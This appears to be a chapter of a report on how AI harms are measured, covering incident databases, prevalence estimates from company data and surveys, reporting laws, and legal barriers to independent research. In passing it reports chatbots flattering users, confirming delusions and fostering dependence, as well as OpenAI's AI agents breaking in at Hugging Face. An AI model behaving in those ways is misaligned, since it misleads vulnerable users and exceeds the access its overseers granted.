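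VAERS worked as intended in 1999. It had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies after a new rotavirus vaccine, and in July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine's use. Researchers then compared babies with and without the condition and confirmed the link, at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated babies. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Doctors also noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

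VAERS also shows how report counts can mislead. During the pandemic, opponents of vaccination quoted the number of deaths in the database as though vaccines had caused them all. A report shows only that a death came after a vaccination, and when a country vaccinates millions of elderly people, many will die in the following weeks for other reasons. Publicity also encourages people to report, so the number of reports can rise even if the risk stays the same.

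Reports of harm would be harder to interpret for chatbots than for vaccines. A vaccination has a date, and health agencies know roughly how many doses people have had and how common most illnesses are without vaccination. A chatbot user may have had a thousand conversations over a year, during which the company changed the model several times. Only the company knows how many people used each version, and nobody has good background rates for losing friends or believing that software is alive.

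Differences in who reports complicate even simple questions. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but files half of the complaints about its lending software. Its members are complaining at four times the rate of other applicants. The software may be treating them worse, or they may be quicker to complain. If the administrator assumes that no group is more than twice as ready to complain as another, at least a twofold difference in treatment remains. An earlier method by members of the same team builds in an assumption of this sort, so its conclusions depend on that assumption being right.

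People can also file false reports in bulk, or never hear that a reporting system exists. Researchers can instead collect complaints that people have already made. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged 575,000 of 5.7 million Reddit posts as being about AI harm. Nearly half expressed ordinary frustration, and 14% described psychological distress. In a manual check, about three in ten of the flagged posts were not about AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the public. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

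Still, the posts revealed at least one harm that experts might not have listed, the grief people feel when a company withdraws or changes a chatbot they have grown attached to. A company that makes its chatbot less warm in response to one group's complaints may therefore lead another group to complain.

### What the states' lawsuits cite

In December 2025, before either group of researchers had published, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", in a letter available from the Iowa Attorney General. News stories and private lawsuits had already made the subject familiar.

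Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses independent measurement, but its argument that ChatGPT is unreliable begins with other kinds of evidence. It cites the broadcasters' test of news answers, which found that 45% had at least one significant issue, but treats that figure as the share containing errors. It also cites a review of 47,000 conversations, which PPC Land identifies as a Washington Post analysis. The Post found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is relevant to sycophancy, but the Post used conversations that people had shared publicly, which may not be typical.

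Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states share lawyers, their complaints contain long identical passages, and much of their case resembles the one against Meta. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human feeling to make people dependent on the chatbot.

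Those allegations closely match what the Human Line Project's contributors describe, but this does not show where the states got them. The chat-log study came out before all nine lawsuits, and the King's study before the last eight. Bernard and Hendrix do not identify any research behind the claims about delusions. They report that the states cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Florida also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about the sycophantic update, according to PPC Land. OpenAI's own statements have an advantage for lawyers over a support group's files, because OpenAI can't object that they came from a self-selected sample.

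## Incident databases and estimates of how common a harm is

A support group hears mostly from people who have found it. An incident database is broader, since it publicly collects reported cases in which any AI system caused or nearly caused harm. But its counts also rise with press attention and with use of the systems, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate how common a harm is.

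### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit incidents they read about in the news. Its founders modelled it partly on a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, Mengesha and colleagues report. Most of these contributors come across the articles rather than searching for cases.

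Editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors put all articles about one event, and any later lawsuit, into a single record. They write a short description and label who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the records by type of risk. The AIID held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, about twice as many as in 2024.

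The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated nearly all of this work. It says its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) draws on 150,000 news sources worldwide. Software groups articles about the same event, and a language model labels each article as describing an incident, a hazard (something that could have led to harm) or neither. The event takes the most common label among its articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model also records the type of harm, its severity and the country. AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. Some are duplicates, because the software compares only articles that appear within four days of each other and so can treat a lawsuit filed months after an accident as a new event.

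People curate the third large collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases, dropping duplicates and AIM entries in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from AIM alone.

The rules for merging and labelling entries can create the appearance of a trend where there is hardly any. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, the number of people or conversations affected seemed to rise from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 2025 entries accounted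 for almost all of that increase. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

### Six chances to disappear

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The harm might be, for example, that a 15-year-old gradually stops seeing her friends and spends her evenings talking to a companion chatbot.

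Detection comes first, and her parents may notice nothing for months, since teenagers often withdraw a little. Attribution requires somebody to connect the change with the chatbot, when school, her phone or depression would explain it equally well. Recording requires somebody to make and keep a record, but she may delete her conversations, and no doctor or teacher has a form for this. Disclosure requires a person or company willing to make the case public, but her family may prefer privacy, and the company has little reason to come forward. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their study.

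If a journalist does write about her, the article must still get into the database, which is the capture stage. Either an AIID contributor must happen to read it or AIM's software must pick it up. The last stage is scope. The AIID defines an incident as an event, and her bad year does not fit that definition because no particular event occurred in it.

By December 2022, the AIID's editors had a backlog of reports that described a risk but no specific harmful event (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). The AIID now files such reports as "issues". Under its current guide, a chatbot's wrong answer is usually an issue or a product error unless someone relied on it and suffered a concrete harm. A test that finds errors in 13.9% of answers about voting therefore adds no incidents to the database unless an identifiable voter is harmed.

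Losses compound across the six stages. If 90% of cases pass each stage, 53% reach the database, but if half pass each stage, 1.6% do. Two harms that affected the same number of people could therefore differ 34-fold in the number of cases recorded.

### Children in the news

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Researchers labelled each incident with one main harm to the individual child and one to society.

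| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Share of all 1,331 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 | 24% |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 | 10% |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 | 6% |
| Self-harm | 69 | 5% |
| Emotional distress | 36 | 3% |

Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how often children suffer each harm. They expect dependence and subtle persuasion to be under-counted, because both build up in private and rarely produce anything to report. Two of their cases show how this happens. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The case had pictures, identifiable victims, a prosecutor and English-language coverage from Reuters, and it passed every stage within weeks.

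The other case is a 14-year-old boy who spent months in a close relationship with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI and died by suicide in 2024. The public learned about the relationship because of his death. The study classes the harm as loss of life, under physical harm, so its count of psychological harms leaves out the months before he died. A child with the same attachment who only became lonelier would probably not be counted at all.

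Jiao and colleagues say that the three databases rely mainly on English-language reporting, but they did not record the country of each incident and so cannot show how many cases are missing from non-English-speaking countries. AIM supplied 86% of the incidents, so the results also depend heavily on one system for scanning news. The study contains no accounts directly from children, because every case reached the researchers through a journalist, lawyer, official or company.

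A change in a harm's share of media coverage does not reliably show whether the harm is becoming more common. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of coverage over time. Because the shares always add up to 100%, a wave of stories about fake images can make privacy problems seem to be shrinking when they are growing.

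### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to get round these problems by estimating harm and exposure separately. They start with a question in a fixed form, which names the people or conversations at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. They then estimate the amount of harm (H) and the amount of exposure (E) in two periods and calculate

change in harm per exposure = (H₂ ÷ H₁) ÷ (E₂ ÷ E₁)

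They call a problem "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. A problem is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. When the data are too poor, they do not classify the problem, as with cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

A source that records only 1% of cases can still show the trend between two years if it records the same share in both. That condition is unlikely to hold for sources that rely on press coverage, because press interest in AI has changed.

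Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a response as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Nobody has counted such conversations across all chatbots, so they estimate the number from other figures.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To estimate how many Americans this might be, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January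 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. If 0.15% of them had such conversations, the number would have risen from 51,000 Americans a week to about 365,000.

They then needed the share of bad responses. From OpenAI's published test results they inferred about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. Adding up the months gives these totals:

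| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.56 |

Total harm grew by about two thirds, while harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its earlier level. The team therefore classed the problem as "mitigating". They ran a simulation that allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 59% chance that "mitigating" is right and a 10% chance that the problem is escalating, and the remaining 31% could not be classified.

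Annual totals don't show how the number of bad responses changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 (60% of 51,000) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (8% of 365,000). The weekly number would have risen for well over a year and then fallen to about where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

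### What the example takes for granted

The calculation depends on at least six assumptions:

- The 0.15% rate, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held throughout 2024 and 2025.
- Americans raise the subject as often as other ChatGPT users, and users of other chatbots raise it as often as ChatGPT's users do.
- Other chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT's default model, whatever the user's age and however long the conversation.
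- Each company's share of web traffic matches its share of users.
- Each affected user has one relevant conversation a week.
- ChatGPT gives bad responses as often in ordinary use as in OpenAI's tests.

The last assumption is the weakest, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. A bad response in these tests also did not necessarily encourage self-harm, because OpenAI graded responses on several safety conditions.

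The estimate of 243 million weekly American users looks too high as well. It equals about nine in ten American adults, but the Pew survey of chatbot use found that only about half of adults use chatbots. The estimate probably counts people twice if they use two chatbots.

Generalising from ChatGPT may hide the worst risks. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Companies design such products to be agreeable, so their responses may be worse than ChatGPT's.

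The 0.15% has no effect on the 0.56 ratio. Doubling the 0.15% in both years would double every total and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio is the average share of bad responses in 2025 divided by the share in 2024, so the encouraging result depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

Those tests do not all give the same result. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but when clinicians working with OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. A 52% reduction would lower the 60% rate to about 29%, which would mean about 105,000 bad responses a week in December 2025, more than three times as many as in January 2024. Harm per conversation falls either way, so that conclusion is fairly safe for ChatGPT. Whether total weekly harm had risen or fallen by the end of 2025 depends on which of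 OpenAI's tests is more accurate.

### Dividing headlines by usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, attempts a similar calculation for frontier AI as a whole. It combines AIID incidents, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures into one index and several measures of use into another. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. The fall appeared in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that each left out one or two data sources.

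This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies' spending on AI models grew 25-fold in those two years, but newspaper coverage of AI did not, and the AIID's contributors could hardly have submitted 25 times as many stories. The ratio would therefore have fallen even if each use had remained equally dangerous. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing under-reporting is the main bias in the AIID figures.

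One of Trout and colleagues' comparisons avoids this problem by taking both numbers from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. That figure has its own bias, because a company that improves its detection finds more violations. They call their overall result "directional but not definitive". Trout works for an AI insurance underwriter, which has a commercial interest in showing that it can price the risk.

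### Whoever has the logs has the denominator

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users discuss suicide plans with it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimate, so the rate implied about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI gave the same estimate for users showing signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Outsiders could not have produced any of these figures. OpenAI had little to gain from announcing the suicide figure, which is a reason to take it seriously. But OpenAI chose what to count, and it released the figures in an announcement about how much ChatGPT's responses had improved.

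The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two thirds of the 0.15%, unless the company had corrected for them. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these. If the figure later fell to 0.10%, nobody outside the company could tell whether fewer users were in distress or OpenAI had changed its definition.

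This dependence limits how independent any outside estimate can be. Mengesha and colleagues chose their own question and did the calculation themselves, but they could do so only because one company had chosen to publish a rate. By May 2026 Google had released no such figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, so outsiders who want to compare the two products have to assume that their rates are the same.

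### Anthropic reads its own conversations

Anthropic has published more than a single rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic.

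To protect users' privacy, the team used software to read the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The team could rarely tell what users believed or did afterwards, so they mainly rated the potential for harm. For instance, a conversation was rated as having severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

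That happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. Another 0.018% contained signs that a user had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

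This sample includes ordinary conversations, unlike the donated logs of people who had already suffered delusions, so it can be used to estimate a rate. But the accuracy check provides little evidence about the rarest category. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so a moderate case rated as severe would still pass the check. Severe cases are fewer than one in 1,000, so a few such mistakes could change their rate considerably.

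Conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users gave lower ratings mainly when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Incident databases that rely on complaints can therefore miss harms that users don't recognize. For example, someone who wrongly believes a chatbot has exposed a plot against them is unlikely to report it.

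The study covers one product, and Claude's users may differ from other people. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where problems were rare, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for harm. A chatbot built for companionship could therefore have a far higher overall rate. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. Someone who talks to Claude every evening for a year may produce hundreds of conversations that each look harmless, and may never mention the friends she has stopped seeing. The researchers therefore say their figures for actual harm are probably a minimum. OpenAI has also said that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

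Nobody can use the two companies' figures to decide which chatbot is safer, because the figures measure different things. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations. OpenAI's own estimate for suicidal thoughts falls to 0.05% as a share of messages, even though that count includes indirect signs. Anthropic has published the instructions it gave its model, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own logs, but outsiders would need access to those logs.

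### Asking the public

Researchers can use a population survey to cover every chatbot at once, without needing a company's permission. Mengesha and colleagues cite several US surveys. In October 2025, 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. That December, 32% of adults said they had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024, and only 15% of those users had used a product from a healthcare provider. Earlier in 2025, 52% of teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% said they used them for emotional support.

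These are measures of exposure, which surveys are good at collecting. Surveys can also include people who have stopped using a chatbot or never used one, who are missing from a company's logs. Researchers can ask about sleep, friends and work, which users may never mention in a conversation with a chatbot. If they survey the same people repeatedly, they can see whether loneliness came before or after heavy chatbot use.

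Surveys are much worse at measuring something as rare as OpenAI's 0.15%. Even if every answer were accurate, researchers would need to survey about 64,000 users to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value. If one respondent in 200 ticked the wrong box, mistakes would outnumber real cases by more than three to one. People in a crisis are also less likely to answer a survey.

A company can count rare conversations but doesn't know what happened to the people in them. Surveys collect information about people's lives, but without a record of what the chatbot wrote. To get both, researchers could recruit people at random and ask them to share their chats as well as answer questions. They would still need a very large sample to study suicidal thoughts, but a much smaller one for common problems such as heavy use and lost sleep.

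### Why reporting laws add little

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mostly for dramatic events. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The authorities do not have to combine or publish these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

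California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower still. They apply to a few developers of the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires companies to make their incident reports public. A shopper who pays 7% too much or a voter who gets the wrong deadline would not appear in any of these reports, even if companies fully complied with the law.

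American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks in public filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and for 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of news. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's filings before and after the changes mentioned no risk of that type. Losses spread across other businesses matter to a company's investors only if they eventually cost that company money.

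Researchers have proposed broader systems. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and creating an agency to investigate them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs and give them to investigators, since public databases rarely contain enough detail to establish a cause. Both proposals would help with harms that somebody has noticed, but Mengesha and colleagues conclude that researchers need prevalence surveys and company data for harms too diffuse or private to report. The AI Act comes closest to requiring such data, because it obliges providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but it does not specify how providers should analyse the data they collect.

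## Legal and commercial limits on outside measurement

Few laws require AI companies to publish how often their products cause harm, so outsiders mostly have to collect the evidence themselves. The organisations they study can often stop them by closing their accounts, going to court or asking a legislature for a new law. These organisations usually cite privacy or accuracy, sometimes with good reason.

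### Louisiana's rules for community air data

Kimbrelle Kyereh lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks in St. Rose, Louisiana. In 2023 she began collecting air samples in her yard for a local environmental group. *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) reports that she stopped after the state passed the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act (CAMRA) in 2024, and quotes her as saying, "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to."

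CAMRA applies to groups that run air-monitoring programmes and exempts monitoring by industrial companies. Six community groups challenged it in federal court in May 2025. Their lawyers, Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*, describe these main requirements:

- A group that wants to allege a violation of clean-air law must collect its data by the methods that the EPA designates for official monitors.
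- A group that does not use a state-accredited laboratory must publish a quality certificate for its methods or equipment along with its analysis.
- Any release of data must explain how to interpret the numbers, including their limitations, their uncertainties and the comparable legal standard.
- Community data are insufficient to prove that a plant broke the law, even if the group followed every rule. Nobody may use or disclose non-compliant data in support of a fine or an enforcement action.

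Louisiana's general environmental law sets the penalties at up to $32,500 a day, with another $1 million if the violation is intentional. On the plaintiffs' reading, a group that left an offending chart on its website for 30 days could owe $975,000, even if it had made an honest mistake.

Compliance is also expensive. Environmental Integrity Project's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) cites a state estimate of $791,000 for each official monitoring site, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run it. A single approved monitor typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, still far more than most groups can pay. In Kibugi's *Federal and State Leaders Turn Their Backs on Pollution Monitoring* (2026), Caitlion Hunter of RISE St. James, one of the plaintiffs, also objects that the approved particle monitors are suited to long-term measurement at a fixed place, not to sudden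 spikes. Residents who sampled air with buckets had the same dispute with regulators twenty years earlier.

CAMRA's rule on explaining data is good practice. It would have required the residents of New Sarpy to say that their benzene reading and the state standard covered different periods. But the rule applies to only one side, so it would not have required Shell and Motiva to add that meeting state standards did not prove Norco's air was safe.

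### Evidence or speech

The six groups argue that CAMRA violates their First Amendment rights to speak and to petition the government, and that it conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act, which lets anyone sue a polluter. Louisiana replied that it may decide what air-quality evidence is admissible in enforcement proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Defends Law Limiting Community Air Pollution Monitors* (2025). The state's lawyers compared CAMRA to the hearsay rule, which generally keeps second-hand statements out of court. They said the groups could still measure the air, publish their results and campaign. They called any injury "self-imposed" because the groups had stopped work out of fear and CAMRA has no penalty scheme of its own.

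If CAMRA did only what the state's lawyers describe, it would be a fairly ordinary law. Courts routinely exclude unreliable evidence, and a company facing a large fine can reasonably demand an accurate measurement.

*Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) answers that the hearsay rule binds everyone in a case, whereas CAMRA binds only community groups. CAMRA does not contain the word "evidence", and its rule on communication covers any release of data, even outside a court case. In February 2025, Louisiana's environment department had also described CAMRA as setting standards for outsiders who monitor the air. State officials could have removed much of the fear by promising not to seek penalties for publication, but the groups' lawyers say the officials made no such promise.

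The threat alone stopped several groups, although they had not alleged any enforcement action against them. Micah 6:8 Mission, another plaintiff, had used coloured flags and Facebook posts to tell neighbours when the air was bad, but it stopped sharing its findings. In May 2026 Kibugi reported that a court had barred Louisiana from enforcing the penalty while the case proceeds, and that the group had begun to publish again. The order does not settle whether CAMRA is constitutional.

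Kentucky and Ohio have since passed similar laws. In October 2026 an Ohio county court struck down that state's version in a case won by Case Western Reserve University's environmental law clinic (Case Western Reserve University, 2026). The decision does not bind courts in Louisiana.

### Screening and proof

Cheap sensors can be inaccurate. In 2021, EPA scientists reported that uncorrected readings from PurpleAir particle sensors, which several of the plaintiffs use, were about 40% too high across most of the United States. They also published a correction that accounts for humidity. The EPA now shows readings from such sensors beside its official ones on a public map of wildfire smoke. As with the nitrogen dioxide tubes in Flanders, comparison with official stations can remove much of any consistent error.

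Businesses say community air readings are not good enough to justify a penalty. In Floodlight's *America’s air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters*, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's lawyer, Tony Long, compares such a penalty to stopping a driver because of "an uncalibrated speed gun". That is a reasonable objection to a fine, but a doubtful reading can still justify sending an inspector with a better instrument. Environmental agencies did roughly that in Norco in 1998 and found the leak at Shell's plant. Chemours, a chemical company that lobbied for Kentucky's law, told Floodlight that it objects to enforcement based on community results only when officials have not verified them first. A law could require that verification and still let residents submit any results they had.

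Under CAMRA, a group that bought approved monitors and followed every rule still could not use its data to prove a violation. Concern about accuracy is hard to accept as the reason for that restriction. In West Virginia, lawmakers drafted a compromise that would have let regulators use community data from monitors that met the manufacturer's standards. A Chemours official wrote that the draft "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent." This suggests that the company wanted to keep regulators from using community data, but it does not prove bad faith, because a manufacturer's standards may be much looser than the EPA's.

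Regulators also have to compare imperfect data with having no data, which is the alternative near many plants. Alexander found that ten of Louisiana's 25 largest industrial air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. The state does not monitor ethylene oxide, chloroprene or formaldehyde, which researchers blame for most of the cancer risk from air pollution in its industrial corridor. Plant operators can also look up which days most of the state's monitors for toxic chemicals take samples.

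The Louisiana Chemistry Association, a trade group, helped draft CAMRA. Its president, David Cresson, says the law only holds enforcement data to minimum EPA standards and leaves residents free to monitor for their own information. But the association has repeatedly fought bills that would make plants measure the air at their fences. In opposing them, one of its staff warned of "unnecessary paranoia" and lawsuits over false readings. If the association won both arguments, people living near the plants would have very few measurements that a regulator could act on.

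Funders can stop measurement by withdrawing money, without disputing the accuracy of the results. A $500,000 federal grant was meant to pay for monitors in 27 Louisiana communities, but the Trump administration cancelled it after the Louisiana Environmental Action Network had installed them in four.

### Facebook and its researchers

A platform can stop researchers without legislation, because it writes its own terms of service and can close the accounts of anyone who breaks them. Facebook did this to the New York University team that ran the Ad Observatory. About 16,000 volunteers had installed the team's browser extension, which copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanations of why they had been targeted. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements did not include that targeting information.

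In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project. They also lost access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts, which they needed for other research.

Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that an FTC privacy order required it to act. It had some reason for concern, because a few years earlier about 270,000 people had installed an academic's personality quiz that also collected data about their friends. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on as many as 87 million people this way, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

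The argument was much weaker in this case. The researchers said the people who had not agreed were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect friends' posts. Facebook soon conceded to reporters that the order had not required it to close the accounts. Two days after the closures, Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, noted this concession in a letter to the company and added that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

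Facebook had a better privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch, because the group's Instagram extension did collect other people's posts, although AlgorithmWatch deleted them on arrival. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection and might also break European privacy law. AlgorithmWatch says Facebook warned of "more formal engagement" if the two could not resolve the matter.

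AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of a lawsuit it could not afford, and ended the project that July. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the group to comply with its terms and continue. Both accounts may be sincere, since a company's lawyers may intend such a phrase as a routine next step, while a small nonprofit has to consider what a court case would cost. A public dispute over how AlgorithmWatch handled people's posts would have been more useful, because outsiders could have checked the facts.

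### Terms of service for AI products

AI companies have similar terms. OpenAI forbids users from automatically extracting output from its products or bypassing its protective measures. Anthropic bans automated access to Claude except through its API or with its permission. A researcher who uses a script to ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about voting through its ordinary website would therefore break these rules.

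A nonprofit can obey these terms by using the developer interface, but the company can then object to the results, as Anthropic did to part of Innovating for the Public Good's election test. To test the product voters use without breaking the terms, the nonprofit would have to type each question by hand or ask for permission. At two minutes a question, 1,000 questions would take about 33 hours for each chatbot, and researchers would have to repeat the work to detect changes over time.

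Companies have legitimate reasons for these bans. Scripts can overload a service, and competitors can use large volumes of output to train their own models. A chatbot's operator also cannot easily distinguish people seeking instructions for a weapon from researchers testing whether the chatbot will provide them, so a company's ordinary defences can shut out good-faith testers. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned his account.

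For outside researchers, losing an account is usually a bigger risk than prosecution. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it illegal to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. Researchers feared for years that breaking a website's terms might violate the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that academics would not commit a crime under the Act if they broke job sites' terms by creating false profiles to test for discrimination.

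The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse parts that are open to them. It did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put something off limits or whether a technical barrier, such as a password, is required. A chatbot that requires an account has such a barrier, so a tester who opens a new account after a ban has less legal protection than someone who copies a public web page.

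Companies can also sue for breach of contract. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, an appeals court held in 2022 that the copying probably did not break the computer-crime law. LinkedIn still won because a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

Existing legal exceptions fit security research better than research on diffuse harm. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Someone looking for a way to steal passwords from a chatbot can cite that policy, but someone measuring whether the chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish may not be able to, because a bad answer is not obviously a security flaw. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI bias and other harms from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers'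 difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own services, a problem copyright law could not fix.

Criminal law also restricts some tests, for good reason. In many countries, producing a sexual image of a child is a crime even for a researcher testing whether an image generator will make one. Still, nobody should need a company's permission to find out. In November 2025 the British government proposed authorising organisations to run these tests under safeguards, which would keep the prohibition for everyone else without leaving the measurement to the company alone.

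### Lawsuits and visas

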